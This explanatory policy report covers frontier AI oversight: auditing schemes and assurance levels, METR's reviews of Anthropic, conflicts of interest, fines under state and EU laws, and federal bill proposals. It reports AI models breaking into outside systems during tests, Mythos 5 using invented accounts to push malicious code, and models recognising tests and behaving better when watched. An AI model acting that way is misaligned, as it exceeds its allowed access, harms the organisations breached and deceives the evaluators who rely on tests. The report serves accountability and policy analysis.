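- Independence: Before the 2008 financial crisis, issuers of securities paid the agencies that rated them, and the ratings lost the public's trust. AI companies that pay their own evaluators would create a similar conflict. FINRA's board must have more public governors than industry ones, but critics worry that the interests of the public governors can shift over time.
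- National security: The body would learn about dangerous abilities before anyone else and would have early access to every developer's models, so foreign spies would target it. FINRA has never had to protect anything comparable. Too close a tie to the intelligence agencies would compromise the body's public role, but too loose a tie could leave dangerous abilities unexamined.
- Legitimacy: Allied governments may not accept an American body that the industry funds as the judge of international standards. The public may not trust one that tests for what companies and security agencies fear but ignores jobs, privacy and inequality.
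- Access and talent: Companies currently decide, one release at a time, what outside evaluators may see. The people who can test frontier models well increasingly work for private companies.
- Measurement: Models outgrow the tests, and a certificate is soon out of date if the system keeps changing.

Frazier is more hopeful about legitimacy, since other countries might accept an independent system more readily than one that the US government runs alone. Both views may be right, because foreign governments could prefer a private body to an American agency without trusting either.

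Nguyen and colleagues don't treat these questions as reasons to delay. Their main remedy is to separate three jobs that FINRA-style plans tend to combine. AI companies would not fund the work of defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, but they would pay for shared testing tools through an engineering group such as MLCommons. The third job, evaluation, would have its own structure and funding.

Paying for the rule-making with outside money would reduce the conflict of interest where it does most harm, because a lenient definition of "safe" affects every later test. FINRA's members, by contrast, pay for the rule-making as well as the inspections. The Standards Authority would do nearly the reverse of what Nguyen and colleagues recommend, since three of the companies that have to meet the standards are planning the body that will write them. Even with outside money, some of the people best qualified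 to write the definition would have a conflict of interest, because they own shares in an AI company or hope to work for one.

### Competition law and the Constitution

Companies that agree on safety rules may break US competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals, even if their intentions are good. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The Court rejected the association's argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, which is much like the argument about a race to the bottom in AI.

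Standards bodies can also be liable for how their members use them. In the 1970s an official of a boiler-parts company helped draft an interpretation of an engineering society's safety code, which the company's salespeople used to suggest that a competitor's product was unsafe. The Supreme Court held the society liable in 1982. An AI standards body could face a similar claim if developers used its tests to discredit a cheaper rival.

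Shared rules for testing and reporting incidents are probably fairly safe under competition law, because courts usually weigh the benefits of a technical standard against any harm to competition. The industry-wide slowdown in Hassabis's plan would be riskier, since an agreement to delay products looks like an agreement to restrict supply. Government supervision can reduce that risk. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that competition law did not apply to the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions, because Congress had given the SEC power over them. The Standards Authority would have no such supervisor, so a slowdown would have the least legal protection of its measures, though it might matter most in a race.

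Government backing creates a different problem, because the Constitution limits how far Congress can hand public power to private groups. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let larger coal producers and their miners set hours and wages for others in the industry. Four years later, it upheld a revised system in which coal producers proposed minimum prices and a public commission made the final decision. In 2024 a federal appeals court applied similar reasoning when it ruled that FINRA probably couldn't expel the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

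An AI body that could block a release would therefore need a public agency with real power to overrule it. If the agency had to confirm each decision within, say, ten days, the body would keep most of its speed. The agency would also need staff who could judge the evidence themselves, but a shortage of such people in government is one of the main reasons to delegate the work.

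## Who can check that a company meets a standard?

If outsiders can't tell a careful developer from a careless one, a developer earns nothing from the money it spends on being careful. Suppose business customers would pay $110 million a year for a careful developer's model and $90 million for a careless one's, and being careful costs $12 million. If half of the developers are careful and customers can't tell which, they will pay about $100 million for either model. The careful developer keeps $88 million and the careless one keeps $100 million, so each careful developer has a reason to stop. Once they all have, the price falls to $90 million, even though customers would have paid $20 million more for care that costs $12 million.

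Economists call this adverse selection, and Brundage and colleagues give it as one reason for having audits. If a $2 million audit reliably identified careful developers, they would keep $96 million and careless ones $90 million. But the audit has to be hard for careless developers to pass. Suppose careful developers always pass, careless ones pass by mistake with probability q, and customers treat a pass as proof of care. A careless developer that pays for an audit then expects to keep 90 − 2 + 20q = 88 + 20q million dollars. That is less than the careful developer's $96 million only if q is below 40%.

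Customers have little reason to pay for safety measures that protect only other people, so for catastrophic risks an insurer, a government buyer or a regulator has to act on the audit results. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits of the frontier AI they buy. They also warn that if only some developers take part, the responsible ones will bear the cost while the public stays exposed to risks from the rest.

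### Four levels of assurance

The scheme in *Frontier AI Auditing* covers developers whose models are no more than a year behind the best and who keep the models' weights private. Auditors would check a developer's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. They would look at four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction.

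The audit would cover the whole company, including its computing hardware, its internal use of unreleased models and how it makes safety decisions. A model can pass every test and still be dangerous if the company stores it on a poorly protected server.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, auditors see more and take less on trust.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What a reader may conclude | Can auditors do it now? |
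|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company | A particular system is probably as described, if that information is accurate | Yes, it is the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's statements | The company as a whole probably manages its risks as it says | It is a near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | More direct checks and fewer assumptions | Even subtle errors are less likely | No |
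| AAL-4 | As little as possible on the company's honesty | The company is not deceiving the auditor about anything important | No |

The information could include a model's internal workings, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, minutes of safety decisions and interviews with staff. To protect secrets, the company could show the most sensitive items to a few auditors on its own premises.

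A real claim shows how much the level matters. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Suppose that auditors had then been asked to check whether there were only three:

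- At AAL-1, they might read Anthropic's description of the scan, question its staff and try the search on transcripts with planted break-ins. They could say that the search worked on the transcripts it covered, but they would be trusting Anthropic to have chosen the right ones.
- At AAL-2, they might get the records of all the hacking tests and draw their own sample. If the scan had missed 2% of the tests with internet access, a random sample of 100 such tests would have had an 87% chance of including at least one of them.
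- At AAL-3, they might compare those records with network and computing logs, to find tests that nobody had listed.
- At AAL-4, they would also have to rule out that someone had deleted or forged the logs. Nobody can yet do this reliably for a whole AI company.

There was also a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling material to share with METR. One of them recorded a break-in from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. It found no further cases as serious as the first four. An AAL-1 audit could easily have missed an error like the original one, and Anthropic caught it before METR had looked at the transcripts. An outside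 auditor might still want a different company's model to repeat the review.

An audit's findings can go out of date within days, so Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions under which it is valid and to expire when those conditions no longer hold. They propose combining periodic deep audits with automated monitoring and extra reviews after new releases or serious incidents.

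The scheme is untested. Some of its contributors could gain from more demand for audits because they work for organisations that test, certify or insure AI, including METR, UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company.

### Auditors on the payroll

An internal audit team works for the company but reports to its board, not to the managers whose work it examines. Listed companies and banks normally have one. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, set out three layers that such a team could check at an AI developer:

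- The model: for example, whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect what it can really do, and whether filters hold up under attack. This is the most direct check, but it needs scarce specialists, can hold up releases and goes out of date fastest.
- The systems around the model, such as access controls, monitoring and incident response. These change more slowly, and ordinary IT auditors already have many of the skills needed to check them.
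- Governance, meaning who can stop a release and how a warning reaches them. Such arrangements change rarely and are the cheapest to audit.

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's staff saw an alert in June and let the hacking test continue. A good auditor of the second and third layers would have asked beforehand who had to assess alerts and whether they could stop the test. Testing the model more thoroughly would not have answered those questions.

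Gomez and colleagues favour an audit team that combines a permanent chief audit executive with outside specialists. They also want different audit schedules for different risks. Developers release a major version about every 110 days, so an annual audit of the model would miss two or three versions.

Internal auditors can have broader and more regular access than outsiders, because the company has less reason to fear leaks. But the company pays their salaries, and their reports normally go to the board rather than the public. They can tell directors that managers are cutting corners, which helps if the directors want to know. They can't do much to help a customer choose between two developers, or to make a board give weight to harm that the company won't pay for.

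### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best public record of what outside checking can and can't establish. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developer did not intend. In outline, the argument is that the models probably lacked strong "covert capabilities" (roughly, the ability to do serious harm unnoticed), that Anthropic would very likely have noticed severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage if a model did misbehave.

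METR published its assessment of this argument on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of the report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have redacted the review or stopped its publication, but did neither. METR made small changes after feedback from Anthropic and kept its conclusions.

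Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk had been low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on trust in the alignment training or the safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

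These judgements are consistent. To cause a catastrophe, a misaligned model must be capable of causing one and must get past the safeguards. If there is at most a 1% chance that a model is capable enough, the risk is at most 1%, even if nobody knows anything about its aims. If that chance rises to 50% for the next model, the same argument gives almost no reassurance. METR was relying on the argument that the model wasn't capable enough, while Anthropic needed evidence about alignment and safeguards that would still hold later.

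METR had reached similar verdicts before. In a May review, METR (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the evidence in Anthropic's February report inadequate. The report relied partly on a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only that report, but other evidence, including its own tests, led it to agree. A reader who learned only that METR agreed would therefore have overestimated how well Anthropic had supported its case.

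From 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access to its internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as its own risk team. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports that they also got company hardware and desks, and that Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis, though it could remove confidential details. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still disclose the redactions and say which conclusions depended on the redacted evidence.

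The wider access mattered for an important question, whether AI had doubled the pace of Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report on this point. The public version put the speed-up at "not yet" a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though the company also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement may have been accurate, but it hid how close the estimate was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

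Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing is premature because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra thinks outside investigators should instead produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Developers could then copy one another's methods, scientists could dispute the investigators' judgements, and everyone could see which investigators were any good.

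Brundage and colleagues think that publication alone isn't enough, because many of the details are legitimately secret. Anthropic's redactions support this, but they also leave few people outside the two organisations able to judge whether METR interpreted the key evidence correctly. For narrow claims, such as whether a company ran a certain test, a trusted auditor's word may be enough. It is much weaker support for a broad judgement that the risk is low, because competent experts could examine the same evidence and disagree.

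### When the audited company pays

METR did not charge Anthropic for at least one evaluation this year, but an industry of private auditors would need to be paid, usually by the companies they audit. Each signatory of the White House accord, for example, has to appoint its own auditor by the end of December.

Credit ratings provide unusually clear evidence of what happens when companies pay the agencies that assess them. Investors used to pay for ratings of corporate bonds. Moody's started charging the companies that issued the bonds in 1970, but Standard & Poor's did not do so until 1974. The economists John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared bonds that both agencies had rated. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average than Standard & Poor's. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. The same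 conflict of interest later affected ratings of mortgage securities. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

Financial auditors have a similar problem, because the companies they check pay them. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million to audit its accounts and $27 million for other services, so Andersen risked losing more than the audit fee if it upset Enron. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding debts and inflating its profits. Fear of losing its reputation had not made Andersen careful enough, and its business collapsed too.

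In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit, required the lead partner to hand over to someone else after five years, and made independent directors, instead of managers, responsible for hiring the auditor. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit under the SEC that inspects auditors and can fine or ban them. Companies still pay for their own audits, and the PCAOB's inspections show that auditors need to be checked too. In 2023 it found that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinion in 46% of the audits it examined, though the overall rate is probably lower because it deliberately picks riskier audits.

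An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a stronger remedy. Factories there had hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to assign auditors at random to some factories, pay them a fixed fee from a central fund and recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The effect might be smaller for AI, because a factory's pollution is easier to measure than a model's aims. But the experiment shows that changing who picks and pays auditors can affect both what they report and how the audited companies behave.

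Central assignment would also stop companies from hiring one auditor after another until they pass. In the earlier example, a careless developer with a 20% chance of passing would expect $92 million from a single audit, less than the $96 million it would keep by being careful. If it could keep hiring auditors and hide the failures, it would need five on average, which would cost $10 million, and it would end up with $100 million. Brundage and colleagues propose making this harder through standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers. They also call for other ways to pay auditors.

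After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to certain securities. The final law only required the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC never adopted it. AI developers that can choose their auditors may also resist having auditors assigned to them.

Assigning auditors also requires enough people who understand AI testing, security and corporate governance and don't already work for a developer. If each of the accord's six signatories needed a team of six, the size of METR's at Anthropic, that would take 36 people, each acceptable to the company they audit and independent of it.

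Nobody yet accredits frontier AI auditors, so a company could hire a weak one and still truthfully describe itself as independently audited. Brundage and colleagues propose graded certificates for auditors, with endorsements for specialties. An "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB could revoke them, and the government would have final approval over its standards. A certificate would mean little at first, because the assessors would have few past audits to help them recognize good work.

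### Models that notice the test

An AI system, unlike a company's accounts, may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Suppose a model would misbehave in 5% of real tasks but detects nine out of ten tests and behaves perfectly in those. An auditor would see misbehaviour in only 0.5% of tests. Running more tests of the same kind would make that estimate more precise, but it would still be too low.

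Anthropic's August *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. This possibility also led to a disagreement over the AISI incident in which Mythos 5 invented people to push malicious code into a real project. AISI and Anthropic investigated separately, and both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagreed on why newer models had behaved better. The cause could be improved training, for which a developer deserves credit, or the newer models could just have noticed they were being tested.

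One way to tell these explanations apart is to examine records of real work, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. Most of those records are private, so an auditor who can only send prompts to a model will struggle to examine them. METR (2026) could send prompts to Mythos 5.1 for ten working days before its release. It could also see the model's reasoning and had a questionnaire, an interview and Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, but it had no general access to what the model was doing inside the company.

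### Private auditors and government testers

A company can also end an auditor's access. Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators such as METR to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Gyges adds that METR is too small and too close to the company. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Rules for financial auditors would probably exclude people with such ties.

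Gyges's flat "no" to the title's question goes too far. METR published harsh findings about Anthropic's report while Anthropic still had a veto, and preparing for METR's scrutiny uncovered a break-in that had been missed. But both depended on Anthropic's cooperation. A company with more to hide could decline, so an auditor without legal authority is less useful at the companies that most need one.

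Government testers avoid some of these problems. AISI is publicly funded, so it doesn't need a developer's fees, and its staff can work with classified information about threats. Brundage and colleagues note that tests by AISI and its US counterpart have found safety problems that developers fixed before release. AISI could also test Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards switched off, which few outsiders can do. Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) alongside a separate report from AISI, so readers could compare the two accounts.

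But as Cavanaugh and Camilleri pointed out, AISI can't compel a company to share a model, so it depends on goodwill, as METR does. Governments also have their own interests. A government tester might be lenient with a national champion, or ministers might want a model for defence before testing is finished.

*Frontier AI Auditing* argues for private auditors partly because they could expand faster and work in several countries. A legislature could combine the two approaches by giving a public body the power to demand access and letting it assign accredited private auditors to do most of the work. Illinois has taken a step in this direction by requiring large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. These developers won't be able to decline an audit, but its value will still depend on who chooses the auditor and how much the auditor can see.

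## What do current laws require, and are the penalties large enough to matter?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws specifically for developers of powerful general-purpose AI. The three state laws require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, but let each developer decide how safe its models must be. The EU's law requires somewhat more and carries much larger fines.

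### What each law requires

California's governor vetoed a strict bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, in September 2025, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. New York and Illinois borrowed much of SB 53's wording. The table below draws on the text of the four laws, including AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

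| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Duties since 2 August 2025; fines since 2 August 2026 |
| Who has the main duties | Companies with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same as California | Same as California | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the riskiest (presumed above 10^25 operations) |
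| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Same as California | Same as California | A summary of the training data |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year | No annual audit, but the EU's AI Office can test models itself |
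| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The state laws mostly concern catastrophic risk. They define this as a foreseeable risk of a model contributing to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

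The definition of a reportable incident is narrow too. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if somebody is killed or injured. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into 41 of Hugging Face's servers without injuring anyone. OpenAI would probably have had to report this under SB 53 only if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the incident met that test. An analysis by the California Legislature shows that lawmakers deliberately limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm. The state may therefore not hear about near misses, which are the least harmful warnings to learn from.

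Illinois is the only state that requires an audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls this requirement a shift from transparency to verification. The developer will choose and pay its auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must get access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. These rules are better than the White House accord's, but letting a company pick its own auditor still creates a conflict of interest.

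Other states are starting to regulate the auditors. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that California passed two laws in 2026, one to develop standards for auditors and one to ban anyone from auditing AI without registering. Virginia has asked a commission to recommend a licensing system.

The EU AI Act requires providers of the riskiest models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. A company that refuses to sign the Code of Practice, as Meta did in 2025, still has these duties and must show in some other way that it complies. If an AI Office investigation raises serious concerns about a model, the European Commission can order mitigations or take the model off the EU market. The Act allows a public body to disagree with the developer about whether a risk is acceptable,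 though it doesn't define an acceptable level of risk.

### Fines for breaking your own rules

Under SB 53, a framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including capability thresholds, mitigations, security and the risks of using models internally. New York requires a little more: the developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject. All three states can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, but none sets minimum commitments a framework must contain.

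Suppose one company promises to stop training if its model gives a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon, and a second promises to stop only if its model could build the weapon unaided. Both models turn out to give novices this help, and both companies keep training. Only the first company has broken its promise and can be fined, although the models are equally dangerous.

SB 53 also lets a developer change its safety commitments, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Nearly two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Publication let critics see what Anthropic had dropped and argue about it, but the requirement to publish doesn't stop a company from lowering its standard.

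Larger fines could therefore backfire if nothing else changed. If the fine for breaking a framework were $1 billion, a developer's lawyers would advise it to promise as little as possible. A legal minimum would remove most of this problem, since a company couldn't avoid the fine by weakening its framework below that level.

### How much does a fine deter?

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a potential offender weighs the benefit of breaking a rule against the penalty and the chance of being punished. By this reasoning, a developer that cares only about money will comply when q × F > B, where q is the chance that a regulator detects and proves the violation, F is the fine, and B is what the developer saves by breaking the rule.

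Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). That is about $185 million a day. If delaying a new model reduced revenue by 1%, each day of delay would cost about $1.8 million, more than the largest fine for a first violation in any of the three states.

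The next table uses the earlier example in which a developer saves $20 million by skipping a month of testing. It assumes that the developer has promised to do the tests, or that the EU Act requires them.

| Maximum fine | Amount for Anthropic | Time Anthropic takes to earn it | Chance of paying it that would deter a $20 million saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three states, first violation | $1 million | 8 minutes | None is high enough |
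| New York or Illinois, later violation | $3 million | 23 minutes | None is high enough |
| EU, based on a turnover of $5.6 billion | $168 million | 22 hours | 12% |
| EU, based on a turnover of $68 billion | $2.04 billion | 11 days | 1% |

The table lists the EU twice because the EU bases its fine on the previous financial year's revenue. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $17 billion a year later. Multiplying each by four gives the table's two rough annual figures. For a company growing this fast, the maximum fine is much less than 3% of current revenue. The EU's maximum is still at least 50 times the largest state fine.

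State fines could add up if a court counted several violations. In New York, the fines would exceed the $20 million saving only after eight violations, one fined $1 million and seven fined $3 million each. The laws don't specify whether each day of skipped testing, for example, is a separate violation.

Both California and New York considered larger penalties. California's vetoed SB 1047 had fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train a model for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the maximum fines would have been $100 million and then $300 million. Lawmakers also cut the maximum fine in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million. New York cut its fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York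 Amends the RAISE Act*.

The state fines are probably large enough to make developers publish documents such as frameworks, because anyone can see when one is missing from a company's website, and writing one costs little compared with a $1 million fine. The fines are much too small to deter a company from secretly skipping an expensive test, which saves more money and is less likely to be detected.

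Only the state's attorney general can sue for these fines. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that Illinois and New York expressly bar private lawsuits over violations of these laws. Whistleblowers and Illinois's auditors should make detection more likely. But if an audit raised the chance of a $1 million fine from 10% to 60%, the expected fine would rise from $100,000 to only $600,000. The fine for skipping the audit is at most $1 million for a first violation, which could be less than a thorough audit costs.

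Companies have reasons besides the fine to obey. Executives generally don't want a court to find that they broke the law, and a developer could lose customers, government contracts or staff over a proven violation. These consequences may matter far more than the fine, but they are hard to predict. They will also matter most to developers that already take safety seriously, while the fine is meant to influence the others.

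### When a low minimum reduces safety

Adding a minimum standard to these laws would not necessarily make AI safer. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a "generalist" company that builds a general-purpose AI system and a "specialist" company that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The generalist decides how safe to make the system, and the specialist can then make it safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue.

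In the simplest version, g is the level of safety the generalist provides and s is the final level. If they split the revenue equally, their payoffs are:

- Generalist: s/2 − g²
- Specialist: s/2 − (s − g)²

The squared terms are the costs of safety work, which rise faster as a company does more of it. Without regulation, each company contributes 0.25, so the final level is 0.5.

Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist to sell a product with a safety level of at least 0.49, slightly below the current 0.5. The generalist knows that if it does no safety work, the specialist will do all the work needed to reach 0.49 rather than quit, because it would still make a tiny profit. By doing none, the generalist loses 0.005 in revenue and saves 0.0625 in costs. It therefore stops contributing, and the safety level falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

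The drop can be larger. The formulas imply that the generalist stops contributing once the specialist's minimum is above 0.375, so a minimum of 0.38 would reduce safety by nearly a quarter.

| Minimum for generalist | Minimum for specialist | Final safety | Generalist's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
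| None | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | None | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With suitable minimums for both companies, safety doubles and both earn more than they would without regulation. A promise alone couldn't achieve this, because once the generalist had done its part, the specialist would earn more by doing less than it had agreed. Regulation lets the generalist rely on the specialist to keep its promise. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

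Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version of the model, some weak minimum on the specialist alone will backfire however the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share. The problem disappears if the minimum is at or above the level the product would have reached anyway. The model assumes that companies always obey the minimum and that customers pay for all the safety they get. It therefore doesn't cover harm to outsiders, which is the main reason to regulate catastrophic risk.

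The state laws apply to developers of general-purpose AI models, so they are not the kind of regulation that backfires in the theoretical model. That finding is more of a concern for laws that regulate only the businesses that use AI, such as hospitals or banks, and not the underlying AI model. The EU regulates both general-purpose models and high-risk uses, which is closer to the arrangement that works best in the theoretical model, though only if its requirements are strict enough.

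### Using older laws

The US government also has powers that predate frontier AI. In mid-October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began that summer. It wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026) reported that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

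The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which could include advertising a safeguard that a developer didn't use. The agency often can't fine a company for a first offence and instead gets an order that the company must follow. Breaking that order can lead to a very large penalty. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its previous year's revenue, for violating a 2012 order on privacy. An FTC order could therefore deter a developer much more than the state laws do, but only after the agency had acted against it once.

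A deception case also has the same weakness as a fine for breaking a framework, because a company can reduce its exposure to either by promising less. The FTC's power over unfair practices doesn't depend on promises, but it focuses on injuries to consumers, so it is poorly suited to harm to people who never used the product.

*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Florida has asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Losing the right to develop models would cost OpenAI far more than any of the state fines.

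The government can use older powers without a new law, but companies may not know in advance what it will object to. The research group LawAI argues that Congress should fix the government's reliance on legally questionable powers that weren't designed for frontier AI and give affected companies no due process. In June, export controls led Anthropic to disable two models, which shows how disruptive such powers can be.

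### What Congress has considered

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, supported the state transparency laws but now wants more regulation. In a June essay, he argued that the government should regulate frontier AI much as the FAA regulates aircraft. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), his proposal included mandatory tests for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

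Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, sets out five principles for a federal law:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
- Evaluators would work inside each developer, as METR's staff do at Anthropic.
- Speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without people.
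- The government would help control the pace of the most advanced development.

The plan would let the government block risky training. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Unlike the White House accord, the plan would directly limit speed, the factor that mattered most in Gan's model of the race.

Blocking a model would also be a much larger penalty than a state fine. If a new model would add 10% to Anthropic's revenue, a 60-day block would cost the company about $1.1 billion. That would give developers a strong reason to prepare good evidence of safety before asking for approval. But a mistaken block would be just as expensive, so developers would need a fast way to appeal.

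A confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress was weaker in some respects. Politico published it on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

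Who bears the burden of proof could decide many cases. An aircraft manufacturer has to show the FAA that its design is safe, while under the leaked bill the government would have had to show that a model was dangerous. A rule like the FAA's would keep a model off the market if its test results were as ambiguous as those of Anthropic's biology tests, but the leaked bill would have let the developer release it.

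Members of Congress have made several proposals of their own:

- In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, and states couldn't regulate the development of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.
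- In September, Senate negotiators discussed a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own bill, as Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported. A version they introduced in 2025 would have fined developers at least $1 million a day for deploying an advanced system without taking part in a federal testing programme.
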